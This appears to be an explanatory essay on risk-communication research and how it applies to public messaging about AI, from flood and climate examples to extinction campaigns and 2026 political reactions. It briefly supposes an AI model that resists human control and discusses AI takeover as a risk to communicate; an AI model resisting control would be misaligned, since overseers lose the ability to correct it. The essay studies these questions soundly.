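# Risk communication norms for AI: what an adequate public account of AI threats and of society's response would require

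## What risk communication is, and why AI is a hard case for it

Risk communication is the exchange of information and opinion about a danger among experts, institutions and the people it affects. The term also refers to research on how to do this well, which developed in the 1970s and 1980s through work on nuclear power, toxic chemicals, medicines and natural disasters.

Artificial intelligence is now among the dangers that experts try to explain to the public. Some researchers and company leaders issue extinction warnings, public statements that AI could kill all or nearly all humans or permanently end human control. Others point to present harms such as fraud, biased decisions and injury to vulnerable users, and still others say there is little to fear. Many also say what governments or citizens should do. Frightening or persuading people does not by itself make such a message good. Research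 on risk communication offers a basis for judging these messages, but researchers developed it by studying dangers with a much longer record than AI's.

*Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a National Research Council report advising decision makers in US government and industry, provides a definition that writers on the subject still quote. It distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is an act or phenomenon that could do harm, and its magnitude is the amount of harm that might result, including how serious it is and how many people are exposed. Risk adds the probability that the harm will occur. A river that can rise four meters is a hazard to the town beside it, and the risk depends on how often it rises that far. An AI model that can write working attack code is likewise a hazard, whether or not a damaging attack is likely.

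The committee also distinguished risk messages from risk communication. A risk message is a single statement about a risk, which may include advice. Risk communication is an "interactive process of exchange of information and opinion among individuals, groups, and institutions". This process includes both officials' forecasts about a danger and residents' complaints about how officials handle it.

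The National Research Council judged risk communication by whether the people involved understand the issues better and feel adequately informed, within the limits of what anyone knows. Many organizations instead call a message successful when the audience adopts their view. By the Council's standard, communication can succeed even if people go on to disagree with the official who informed them. The committee worried that if its advice only helped agencies and companies sound more convincing, the public might end up worse served than before.

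### What a message is for

Writers usually give risk communication four functions. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum for groups concerned with existential risk, lists them as helping people understand the risk, changing behavior to reduce it, building trust in the institutions that manage it, and involving people in decisions about it. *Concepts and guidelines for risk communication*, by the German sociologist Ortwin Renn, gives a finer list of nine, which includes teaching decision makers what the public is worried about.

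A message can serve one of these functions well and another badly. Suppose a town's emergency office texts residents at six in the evening that the river will probably top its banks tonight and that everyone on the streets below the church should leave by eight. Everybody leaves, so the text succeeds in changing behavior. But if the water stops just short of the houses, residents who never learned what "probably" meant may conclude that the office was wrong and stay home next time. An hourly forecast with a map and a percentage for each street might have informed them much better without getting them to leave. Neither message gives a farmer a way to tell the office that the evacuation route floods before the houses do.

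Real flood programs show the same confusion. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* (Balog‐Way, McComas and Besley, 2020) cites Demeritt and Nobert's finding that efforts to improve flood communication tend to contradict one another when nobody has established what kind of communication is taking place. Practitioners also don't give the four functions equal weight. Boholm (2019), in *Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice*, interviewed officials about their goals. Educating people was named by 22 of them, influencing what people do by 13, and legitimacy and trust by 5. Participation was not among the six groups of goals that emerged.

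People have disagreed from early on about how hard a risk communicator may push for a particular result. Renn reported that most writers in the 1980s wanted to include behavior change among the legitimate aims, and his own list allowed messages meant to build acceptance of a source of risk or opposition to it. OECD (2002) guidance on chemical risks, which Renn helped draft, is more restrictive. Its stated goal is for people to reach their own balanced judgment, based on the facts and their own interests and values, and it warns against treating communication as a way to convince them that the agency has done the right thing.

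AI campaigners face the same choice, sometimes without noticing. The Effective Altruism Forum guide calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal because it specifies no audience or action, and suggests informing people so that they choose careers that reduce the risk. That goal is easier to measure, but its purpose is recruitment, and a pamphlet could achieve it while failing the National Research Council's test.

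### From numbers to partners

In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1995) described the field's history as a series of hopes, each beginning "All we have to do is". At first, specialists thought they only had to get the numbers right. They saw no need to talk about a risk as long as they kept it at a level they found acceptable, and often nobody asked. When somebody did ask, their silence looked like concealment. So they gave people the numbers, often almost exactly as analysts had produced them. Some readers thought the specialists were being obscure to evade questions, and suspicious readers adjusted the estimates up or down to correct for the bias they assumed. Specialists then tried explaining what the numbers meant, but people who have only heard confident experts can mistake an honest statement of uncertainty for evasion.

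Specialists then tried to show people that they had accepted similar risks in the past, arguing, for example, that someone who drives a car should not object to an industrial plant. Fischhoff objects that people take risks for their benefits, which a comparison of risks alone leaves out. In 1988 the chemical industry's own association published a manual for plant managers that repeatedly warned, in capital letters, that using its table for risk comparisons could severely damage their credibility. Specialists also tried to show people that they were getting a good deal, which took benefits into account, but wording turned out to affect such judgments. The same payment can seem worse than a gamble when it is called a "sure loss" and better when it is called an "insurance premium".

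After that came treating people nicely. Fischhoff says respect matters, but a smooth delivery makes things worse when the message has little substance. The last hope was to make people partners, because they often know things the analysts do not, such as whether their neighbors would follow an official evacuation plan. Fischhoff closed the list with "All of the above" because each step builds on the earlier ones without replacing them, so people treated as partners still need correct numbers.

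Fischhoff called this history speculative because no one had documented the field systematically, and it is best read as an informed participant's memoir. Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, judge that many practitioners still stop after getting the numbers right, passing them on and explaining them a little. They base this on their own observation and that of the statistician David Spiegelhalter, so it is more a considered impression than a measurement. They propose moving partnership up to second place, directly after getting the numbers right. Fischhoff had already argued that the sooner experts ask people about their concerns, the more those concerns can shape the analysis.

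### Why more information did not end the arguments

The habit of stopping at explanation rests on what researchers call the deficit model, the belief that the public disagrees with experts only because it lacks information and will agree once informed. Balog‐Way and colleagues recount that many people in the field in the early 1980s considered expert assessments objective and lay views subjective and irrational, and tried to bring lay views into line with those of experts.

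People who understand a risk equally well can still want different things, because a decision that benefits some of them may harm others. The neighbors of a proposed waste site may understand the engineering perfectly and still object that they are getting a bad deal. Experts' figures also depend on value judgments, which teaching the public cannot settle. Fischhoff's example is the choice between counting premature deaths and counting lost years of life. The second method gives more weight to the deaths of the young, which can change how hazards rank.

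The third piece of evidence came from studies of how people judge risk. Psychologists had experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club rate thirty activities and technologies. As Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, reported, the students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty, while the experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed estimates of annual deaths closely. Laypeople could estimate annual deaths tolerably well when asked, but their judgments of "risk" took in other qualities, which Slovic found to cluster in two groups:

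- **Dread:** the hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and its burdens fall unfairly.
- **Unfamiliarity:** the hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show its effects.

The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all nine qualities that raters considered. Experts described these qualities much as lay people did, but did not count them as part of risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) concluded in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that lay views of risk are consistent, reasonable and richer than experts' views.

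Extinction by AI would score high on both counts, because it is new, hard to observe and as catastrophic as an event can be. Those scores help predict that people will worry about it, but they are not evidence that the worry is either correct or foolish. Fischhoff treats the possible size of a catastrophe as a matter for scientific research, and the weight society should give that possibility as a matter of public policy, on which experts have no special authority. The same distinction applies to AI.

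Many disagreements about risk do rest on mistakes, and Fischhoff hoped that good communication would leave "fewer, but better conflicts". But researchers gave up the assumption that mistakes explain every disagreement and that only the public makes them. According to Renn, whom Balog‐Way and colleagues quote, many people in industry and government still hold it. Fischhoff (2021), in *The Science of Risk Communication*, suggests that the assumption lasts because experts, like other people, overestimate how well they understand others and how well others understand them. They therefore send out messages without testing them, and blame the audience when the messages fail.

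### What AI strains

Methods built for floods, drugs and radiation take certain things for granted, and AI withholds most of them.

The worst outcomes from AI, such as human extinction, have never happened, so any estimate of them rests on argument and judgment. Readers of an extinction warning have no record of past cases to consult, of the kind hydrologists have for floods.

AI systems also change quickly, so a careful account of what they can do may be out of date within months. A drug leaflet can stay accurate for years because the drug stays the same.

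Experts on AI disagree about which outcomes are possible and what would cause them, as well as how likely they are. This condition is known as deep uncertainty.

The companies that build the most capable systems also know the most about them, and much of what the public learns comes from firms with products to sell.

Finally, people can leave a flood plain or refuse a drug, but there is no precaution a household can take against losing control of AI. Protection depends mainly on governments and firms, so advice about it soon becomes political.

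Some of these difficulties do not apply to present harms. Fraud cases leave records, and people can learn to distrust a cloned voice on the phone. The difficulties are greatest for warnings of extinction and for assurances that such warnings are baseless.

Each of these difficulties has precedents. The National Research Council noted in 1989 that the research needed to answer a question has often not been done, and that the people most eager to talk about a risk often have the most at stake in the decision. Its example was ethylene dibromide, a chemical found in grain products in 1984. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called the contamination a long-term problem being handled under existing guidelines. At about the same time, health officials in Massachusetts and Florida were taking the products off shop shelves, food industry experts were playing down the danger, and scientists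 from environmental groups were attacking the government for doing nothing. Shoppers could at least buy something else. AI combines similarly contradictory messages with a danger that people cannot avoid on their own and that no one has seen in its worst form.

People who accept all of this research still disagree about what a public message on AI should do. Some think it should inform readers and leave the choice to them. Others think a danger on this scale calls for messages that move people to act, because a public that understands the threat but does nothing is no safer. Critics of both views want the people who would bear the risk to help decide which harms count, rather than leaving experts and companies to define the risk alone. These groups disagree about how to describe a risk that has no precedent, when the evidence is strong enough to warn, how warnings affect the people who read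 them, which responses a message may urge, and whom the public has reason to believe.

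## The view that public messages should inform and leave the choice to the reader

Supporters of this view argue that people have a right to decide about the risks others impose on them. A company that releases a powerful AI system exposes many people to risks they never agreed to, and they can object, vote or avoid the system only if they know what it might do. An expert who selects facts to get people to back a certain law or accept a certain product makes part of the decision for them.

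Schroeder, in *An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers*, compares scientists who advise governments with doctors who advise patients. A patient has the right to choose a treatment but has to trust the doctor, who has most of the knowledge and cannot pass on all of it in a consultation. Medical ethics therefore requires doctors to help patients decide by the patients' own values, and Schroeder thinks scientists owe policy makers the same. Ordinary readers are in an even weaker position than policy makers because they cannot call in an expert for questioning.

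Steering people also reduces trust. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, recounts that Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, deliberately played down the value of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He later explained that he had done so partly to prevent a shortage among health workers. Listeners who believed him and mainly wanted to avoid infection lost a useful precaution. They also had reason to wonder whether his next advice would describe the evidence or try to manage their behavior. Scientists may have to warn about AI for many years, and each warning will depend on how much trust remains after the earlier ones.

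### Five principles and a misleading range

In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014), the political scientist Robert Keohane, the political theorist Melissa Lane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer turned this outlook into five principles. They ask scientists to be honest, to be precise, to give their audience what is relevant to it, to let outsiders see how they reached their conclusions (process transparency), and to state how uncertain those conclusions are.

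The authors hold that some of these principles matter in themselves, while others are only means to good communication and may be traded off against one another. They put honesty in the first group, calling it "intrinsic to science", so a scientist may not give it up to make a message clearer or more moving. Precision is easier to regard as a means. A figure to the nearest centimeter is worth having only if it helps somebody, and a rougher one that covers the whole danger may help more.

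Their example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments. In its fourth assessment, the panel published a table of projected sea level rise by the 2090s. The IPCC's *Projected climate change and its impacts* (2007) gives the range as 18 to 59 centimeters across six scenarios of future emissions.

The sea rises because water expands as it warms, mountain glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice. Ice sheets can lose ice by melting or by sliding into the ocean. IPBES's *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface* explains that scientists had no models for projecting the sliding, so the panel's authors assumed it would continue at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003.

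The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2007), in *The IPCC sea level numbers*, broke down the central estimate of sea level rise for the warmest scenario. Of the 40 centimeters, 28 came from the expansion of seawater and 12 from glaciers. The ice sheets contributed nothing on balance, because snowfall and melting subtracted 3 centimeters and the assumed sliding of the ice added 3. Oppenheimer told Scienceline (2007) that Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by more than twenty feet, and West Antarctica enough for about fifteen.

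The panel disclosed what it had left out. It stated in the column heading that the range excluded rapid future changes in ice flow, and it warned in the text below that faster flow could add 10 to 20 centimeters and that a larger increase could not be ruled out. In the synthesis report, it told readers not to treat the top figures as upper bounds. In the underlying chapter, the IPCC (2007) explained that the ranges described the spread of model results and that it could not assess how likely those ranges were.

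The 88 centimeters in the panel's previous report included an allowance for uncertain ice behavior, and the new figure of 59 did not. Many journalists missed this, compared the two numbers and announced good news. Rahmstorf estimated that the old models would have given a top figure of about 62 centimeters on the new report's terms. Expectations had hardly changed, and the behavior of the ice looked less certain than before.

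Rahmstorf was in the German delegation at the meeting that approved the summary. The delegation proposed removing the guess about sliding from the table and discussing it only in words. The numbers would have been slightly lower, but readers would have known what they covered. No other delegation supported the idea, and one reason the authors gave against it was that they could not recalculate the figures quickly. The Germans also tried and failed to add a statement that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving an average of 1.2 millimeters a year between 1961 and 2003 when measurements showed 1.8.

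Scientists have argued about the cause. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, blamed a professional habit of caution. Oppenheimer and colleagues blamed a premature drive for consensus, and the letters published as *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) called that charge misleading. Whoever is right, the message was flawed. The panel was honest, but it made its table precise by leaving out part of the bad end of the range, which someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know about.

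An AI company could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it tests whether a new model would help with known kinds of cyberattack or with known pathogens, publishes a low risk figure for each, and adds in a note that it cannot measure whether the model would resist human control. Newspapers will print the figures. The company would inform people better by describing the unmeasured danger in words next to the figures.

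### Five rules and a test of relevance

In 2020 the writer Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence in the journal *Nature*. Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, list them:

- Aim to inform people, without trying to win them over.
- Give a balanced account, but avoid false balance.
- Admit what is uncertain.
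- Tell people how good the evidence is.
- Inoculate people against misleading claims.

Balance means reporting benefits as well as harms, and findings on both sides, in proportion to the evidence. Giving a fringe claim the same space as a well-supported one is false balance. A writer can disclose uncertainty with a range of numbers or with calibrated language, in which words such as "likely" stand for fixed ranges of probability. Readers should also know the quality of the evidence behind an estimate, since two forecasters may both put the chance of a disaster at 10 percent, one after counting a thousand similar cases and the other after thinking through an argument. Inoculating people means warning them in advance about misleading claims they will probably meet and explaining what is wrong with those claims.

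Some of these rules are harder to follow on AI than on vaccines. Experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so it is unclear how much weight a balanced account should give each view. Inoculation also lets the communicator decide what counts as misinformation, and a company could use it to discredit warnings about its own products. Inoculation is safest for claims that readers can check.

The rules rest on the idea that communicators cannot demand trust and can only be trustworthy. In a newspaper article during the pandemic, Spiegelhalter, Freeman and colleagues (2020) told readers to judge sources by their honesty, their competence and their willingness to give all the facts. There is some evidence that sources can admit uncertainty without losing trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020)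 found that people shown a numerical range became less sure of the number, as they should, but trusted its source as much as before. This may not hold for extinction by AI, which is an emotional subject and lies in the future. The experiments took place in Britain and concerned existing facts. The researchers caution that people may find uncertainty about the future harder, and they did not test more emotional subjects such as a person's own risk of cancer.

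The five rules leave open which facts to include. Fischhoff argues that a good message supplies decision-relevant information, the facts that could change what a particular audience chooses to do. His essay *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses bird flu as an example. In October 2005 he and his colleagues asked experts how likely the H5N1 virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put the chance at around 10 percent. Technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures, probably because they saw how worried the health experts were and assumed the chance must be high.

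A 10 percent chance of a pandemic was worrying enough, since 15 percent of those infected were expected to die. Yet Fischhoff couldn't find the 10 percent figure anywhere in the extensive press coverage. People needed that figure, not a detailed knowledge of virology, to plan and, when no pandemic came, to judge whether officials had exaggerated.

*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, applies the same idea to choosing facts. It advises writers to compare the decisions people face with what those people already believe, and to supply what is missing or misunderstood. Omitting what people want to know, or burying it in detail as medicine leaflets do, weakens the rest of the message.

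Fischhoff's test works only when the reader has a decision to make. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a companion chatbot needs to know how such products have hurt children and which settings help. A voter considering a bill that would require outside testing of AI models needs to know what the tests can detect, what is likely to happen without them, and how certain those answers are. If a pamphlet warns that AI may kill everyone but isn't meant to inform any decision, its writers can't tell which facts to include.

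### The mental models method

Communicators usually guess what their readers don't know. Fischhoff and his colleagues developed the mental models method to replace the guess with research. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, and *Primordial and primary prevention programs for cardiovascular diseases*, a review of health programs, describes comparing lay models with expert ones as one of three main approaches to communicating about risk. The work runs in five steps:

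1. Researchers map what experts know. They draw a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to harms, and they mark the points where somebody could intervene.
2. They interview lay people, beginning with open questions so as not to plant ideas, and only later asking about parts of the map that nobody has mentioned. A survey can then show how common each belief is.
3. They compare the two pictures and look for gaps that would change a decision. Other mistakes can stand.
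4. They draft a message that fills those gaps.
5. They test the draft on people like the intended readers, who explain in their own words what they think it means. Then they revise it and test it again.

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why the third step matters. Some homeowners thought that radon contaminated a house permanently. They could know a good deal about the gas and still see no point in testing, because they believed nothing could be done about a bad result. Learning that radon decays within days and that better ventilation solves most problems would help them more than a page on radioactivity.

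Suppose researchers want to help voters judge the AI testing bill. The expert map would start with how developers train a model and what they can observe about its behavior. It would then cover the tools and accounts that users give the model, how it is monitored, and the ability to shut it down, and end with possible harms. Experts disagree about several of these links, so the researchers would have to mark some arrows as disputed or draw more than one map.

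In interviews, researchers might then find people who think that programmers write every behavior of an AI model line by line. These people could reasonably conclude that outside testing wastes money, because the company must already know what its product will do. The message should correct their belief about programming, since developers train models on data and often discover what the models can do only afterwards. The researchers can ignore a mistake about when neural networks were invented. Finally, they would ask voters on each side of the question to paraphrase the draft, and check that both groups understood it the same way.

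Several teams have taken the early steps for AI. *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models* (Ho and Goh, 2025) compares how the public and developers in Singapore think about the risks and benefits of AI in self-driving vehicles. *Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues) reports interviews with 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. Participants raised AI's lack of transparency, its development for profit, and the danger that it will deepen inequality. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner and colleagues had 1,110 members of the German public and 119 experts rate 71 scenarios. They noted that thorough comparisons of this kind remain rare.

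These teams compared beliefs, and none of them set out to write a warning and test it on readers. Their work also shows how the method can go wrong. Brauner and colleagues conclude that better communication should bring public perception closer to expert evaluations, which assumes that the public is wrong where the two differ. But a complaint that companies build AI for profit may not be an error, and researchers who draw their map only from what engineers know will leave it out.

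### Choosing facts without steering the reader

Critics object that nobody can simply inform, because every message leaves things out and whoever decides what to include influences the reader's choice. Desmond, in *The ethics of expert communication*, points out that a scientist could try to avoid this only by reading aloud every article on the subject, and even then would have to choose which articles to read.

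Schroeder gives an example of how much an honest choice about presenting data can matter. The Global Burden of Disease study, the work of more than 2,300 researchers, ranks the world's health problems by the years of healthy life lost to them. Cancer is missing from the top fifteen for 2016, even though cancers together accounted for 213 million lost years, compared with 175 million for ischemic heart disease, which ranked first. The researchers ranked each cancer separately, so lung cancer came nineteenth and liver cancer thirty-second, but they counted all road injuries as one item. Both ways of counting are honest and clear, but Schroeder thinks the choice between them probably affected where millions or even billions of dollars of health funding went.

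Lists of threats to humanity allow the same freedom. An analyst who classes an AI-designed plague as a pandemic and an accident with autonomous weapons as war will rank AI near the bottom. Another analyst with the same beliefs about what might happen can count every threat involving AI as an AI threat and rank AI at the top.

Schroeder accepts that values must guide such choices but argues that they should be the audience's values, not the scientist's. A doctor should tell a strict vegetarian that a pill contains gelatin but need not mention it to a patient who eats ham. By this standard, two scientists with opposite politics should present the same results to the same audience in roughly the same way, and outsiders can check whether they do. For a divided public, Schroeder would favor the most widely held values, perhaps with extra weight for people whose views have been neglected. Schroeder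 also allows scientists to refuse to serve some aims, such as racist ones, and to argue a case if they announce that they are speaking as advocates.

This answers the objection, but communicators must also find out what readers care about. Some readers want to know how AI will affect their jobs or their children, and others want to know whether humanity will survive. An account meant for all of them has to cover both present harms and the risk of extinction, even if its author thinks one of the two is a distraction.

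### Falsehoods that teach

Lepoutre, writing in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, argues that it is sometimes acceptable for experts to tell the public something they know is inaccurate, and to conceal the inaccuracy, if the false belief helps people grasp more important truths.

Lepoutre's main illustration is the ozone "hole". In the 1980s scientists found that the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, had thinned badly over Antarctica. A referee objected to the word "hole" in the title of one research article because some ozone remained, so the title used "decrease" instead. A famous NASA satellite image then showed each wide band of measurements in a single color, which made the thin region seem to have a sharp edge. The picture was simplified and exaggerated, but everybody understands a hole in a shield, and Lepoutre credits the picture with helping the public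 see a real danger.

He also defends a more contentious practice, in which scientists on a panel let an estimate stand as the panel's position even if they disagree with it. Many people take disagreement among scientists as a sign of bad science, and hostile media encourage them to. Disclosing the disagreement could therefore leave the public with less accurate beliefs than presenting a united position would.

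Under Lepoutre's conditions, the expected gain in understanding must exceed the loss, and there must be no honest way to achieve that gain. He thinks both are most likely to hold when a subject is urgent and complex, the public knows little about it, and influential voices are spreading confusion. The scientists must also be accountable to someone, such as a committee of trained citizens who can question a panel and expose abuses. Lepoutre's argument builds on the work of Stephen John, who goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* and denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

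Those who think public messages should inform and leave the choice to the reader can still use the phrase "ozone hole". The US Environmental Protection Agency still uses it and explains that the "hole" is really a region with extremely little ozone. Readers get the image and the correction together, and Lepoutre agrees that a simplification deceives nobody when it is openly presented as one.

Hidden falsehoods are harder to defend. Lepoutre concedes that they bypass people's reasoning, and that hostile critics make exposure more likely in the same conditions where he would allow them. He replies that people can forgive a deception meant to help them pursue their own aims, and that airing disagreement can also damage trust. He admits that existing studies are too coarse to settle whether deception or open disagreement does more harm. Veit, Brown and Earp argue that medicine deserves trust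 only if its practitioners are honest about the limits of research, and they cite evidence that this honesty need not damage trust much. If they are right, experts need falsehoods less than Lepoutre supposes.

His conditions also rule out most uses of the argument for AI. In his climate example, the panel hides a dispute over details to protect a conclusion that the evidence strongly supports. AI experts disagree about the conclusion itself, so falsely presenting them as united about extinction, in either direction, would mislead people on the main point. The practice is risky even for climate, because a coastal planner may need the dissenting high estimate more than any other. The sea-level table had already shown the problem with a range that leaves out part of the danger. There is also no citizens' committee to hold accountable the companies and campaigners that issue many of the messages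 about AI.

### What rules leave to judgment

Desmond objects that honest people who follow every rule still have to choose between explaining the science and giving advice people can use. The most usable advice is a bare instruction, which explains nothing, while a full account of the research, with every dissenting study, may leave people not knowing what to do. Desmond argues that no transparency requirement can set the right balance, because the balance depends on the audience and the stakes.

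His example is James Hansen, the climate scientist who later complained that his colleagues were too reticent about sea level rise. In 1988 Hansen told the US Congress that he was 99 percent confident that the greenhouse effect was causing a long-term warming trend. Other climate scientists objected that the models of the day did not justify the figure. Hansen was relying instead on the rise in carbon dioxide from 280 to 350 parts per million since the nineteenth century, and he found it inconceivable that this would have no effect. He thought he was describing the research accurately, although his critics thought he was being dishonest.

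Desmond says experts should weigh care for their listeners' interests against respect for their ability to decide. He imagines a fire at a packed rock concert, where announcing the fire could start a stampede. Organizers who invent a medical emergency in the band are manipulating the crowd, even if they mean well. If they instead say there is no time to explain and ask people to trust them and leave, they are still withholding the reason, but the crowd knows they are.

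Anyone who speaks about AI will need this kind of judgment, but rules are still useful because they set limits on experts' judgment and let other people check the result. Desmond himself wants scientists to have codes of conduct against distortion and especially manipulation. The concert is also unusual because the crowd has only minutes to leave, while voters have months to consider a law on AI, which is enough time to hear the reasons.

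Process transparency would have prevented much of the dispute over Hansen's testimony. He could have given his 99 percent figure and added that it rested more on the physics of carbon dioxide than on direct evidence of its effect. A researcher who thinks that AI will probably cause a catastrophe can likewise state the estimate, say that it comes from an argument rather than from past cases, and name the step that other experts reject.

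## The view that public messages should move people to act

Supporters of this view judge a warning by what people do after hearing it. If a danger is grave and time is short, they say, a balanced account that nobody acts on has failed, however accurate it was. Emergency officials judge an evacuation order by whether residents leave, and health departments judge a campaign by whether people change their habits. In *The Wages of Fear?*, the political theorist McQueen (2018) describes a classic example, a 1987 Australian television advertisement in which the Grim Reaper bowls down ten human pins. A voice warned that AIDS could kill more Australians than the Second World War, then, with almost no explanation of the virus, told viewers to have one safe partner or always use condoms.

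Facts alone have a poor record of moving people to act. McQueen points out that climate campaigners relied on them for some thirty years. Yet in the decade before she wrote, the share of Americans who thought humans were causing climate change hardly rose, and most people still gave it a low priority.

When the public stays out of a question, other people settle it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elites and institutions decide policy on issues that voters rank low, and that AI is such an issue. The AI industry held more than 530 documented meetings with British ministers while ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), was seeking support in Parliament. The count comes from the forum writer lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

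People who want messages to produce action disagree about what to say. Some want to name the worst outcome plainly. Others want to begin with whatever moves the public, which is usually something closer to people's everyday lives.

### Naming the worst outcome

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people who fear extinction should tell officials so, plainly and often. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. He describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with the worry that AI systems able to improve themselves could wipe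 out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a message, not its tone. A speaker can be polite, tell a senator that he needn't agree, and offer to work with him on whatever they agree about. But someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger should not talk only about terrorists making bioweapons. Someone who considers the danger large also should not ask for attention on the grounds that there is a tiny chance of something terrible, an argument many people have learned to ignore.

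Soares thinks the milder worry is often no easier to accept, and that raising it takes up meeting time and confuses officials who are trying to work out how serious the matter is. In his view, it can also make opponents of people who would support strong action against extinction but dislike new rules for an ordinary industry, and listeners notice when a request doesn't match the fear behind it. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy had already called for stating the full worry. It also said that plenty of other groups were giving a diluted message, and that only the full one could justify a request as large as a worldwide halt.

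Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to write openly about extinction and to seek rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who helped write it concluded that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares paid more attention to how national politicians talked about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would set the country behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established firms from newcomers. Soares could see why both treated AI as a normal young industry, since people who expect it to kill everyone would usually ask for more than annual reports.

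Soares admits that the same events also fit his friend's reading. A critic commenting on his essay argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that the companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill would hardly have changed sides. Soares replied that he had wanted a differently designed bill, which he remembers expecting to be less likely to pass but better for public debate. So by his own account, candor may lose votes in the short run.

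His newer evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that some serious people will tolerate blunt talk, but not that it changes policy.

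The British Parliament offers a better test. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement whose first sentence mentions the risk of extinction. Staffers and members who saw it early on all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing that word. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, and 125 had by May. lgonza reports that about half of the politicians who had not already backed the cause signed after a briefing. Fortune (2026) also reports more than 125 signatories.

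These accounts come mostly from the campaigners themselves. The statement is also milder than Soares's book, since it attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, and asks for binding regulation that the government had already promised. ControlAI called for a ban on superintelligence later, once lawmakers knew the subject better. Its experience supports mentioning extinction from the start, but not necessarily asking for everything at once.

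Blunt talk reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Coxon's letter had more than 100 million views and credited it with uniting three senators behind one bill.

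That probably gives the letter too much credit. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported only a day after Stanciuc that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week, so they had probably been working on it already. Still, the letter did not drive politicians away from the subject. Within a week, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). On September 23, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported a proposal to ban superintelligence outright.

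An official who hears from several candid experts will still hear disagreement. One reader who replied to Soares wrote from the position of someone who puts the risk at about 25 percent. That reader could not honestly say "this should stop" without specifying what kind of stop, because a badly designed one might leave the world worse off.

### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organizations, share Soares's worry about extinction but doubt that talking about it will ever build a popular movement. They give three psychological reasons.

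- **Avoidance of death:** People who are reminded that they will die become defensive and hold on harder to what they already believe. A title like that of Soares's book may catch their attention, but they then dismiss the message.
- **Poor intuition for exponential growth:** People badly underestimate anything that keeps doubling. In the old story of the chessboard, one grain on the first square and twice as many on each square after it come to more than 18 quintillion grains. A forecast in which AI speeds up its own improvement grows in a similar way, so it feels unrealistic.
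- **Lack of personal reference:** People engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the films that depict one make it look like a story about killer robots.

The authors acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and that direct experiments on AI are lacking. One of their own examples also conflicts with their first reason, which predicts that viewers would shut out a film about mass death. They list *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that succeeded in mobilizing the public. They explain that audiences knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, which accounts for why the film felt personal but not for why viewers didn't shut it out.

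They advise starting with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their own message test, where extinction did worst. They expect worry about these themes to create "policy demand", pressure from many groups at once that makes it worthwhile for politicians to act on AI in general. They draw on the example of environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single lasting cause.

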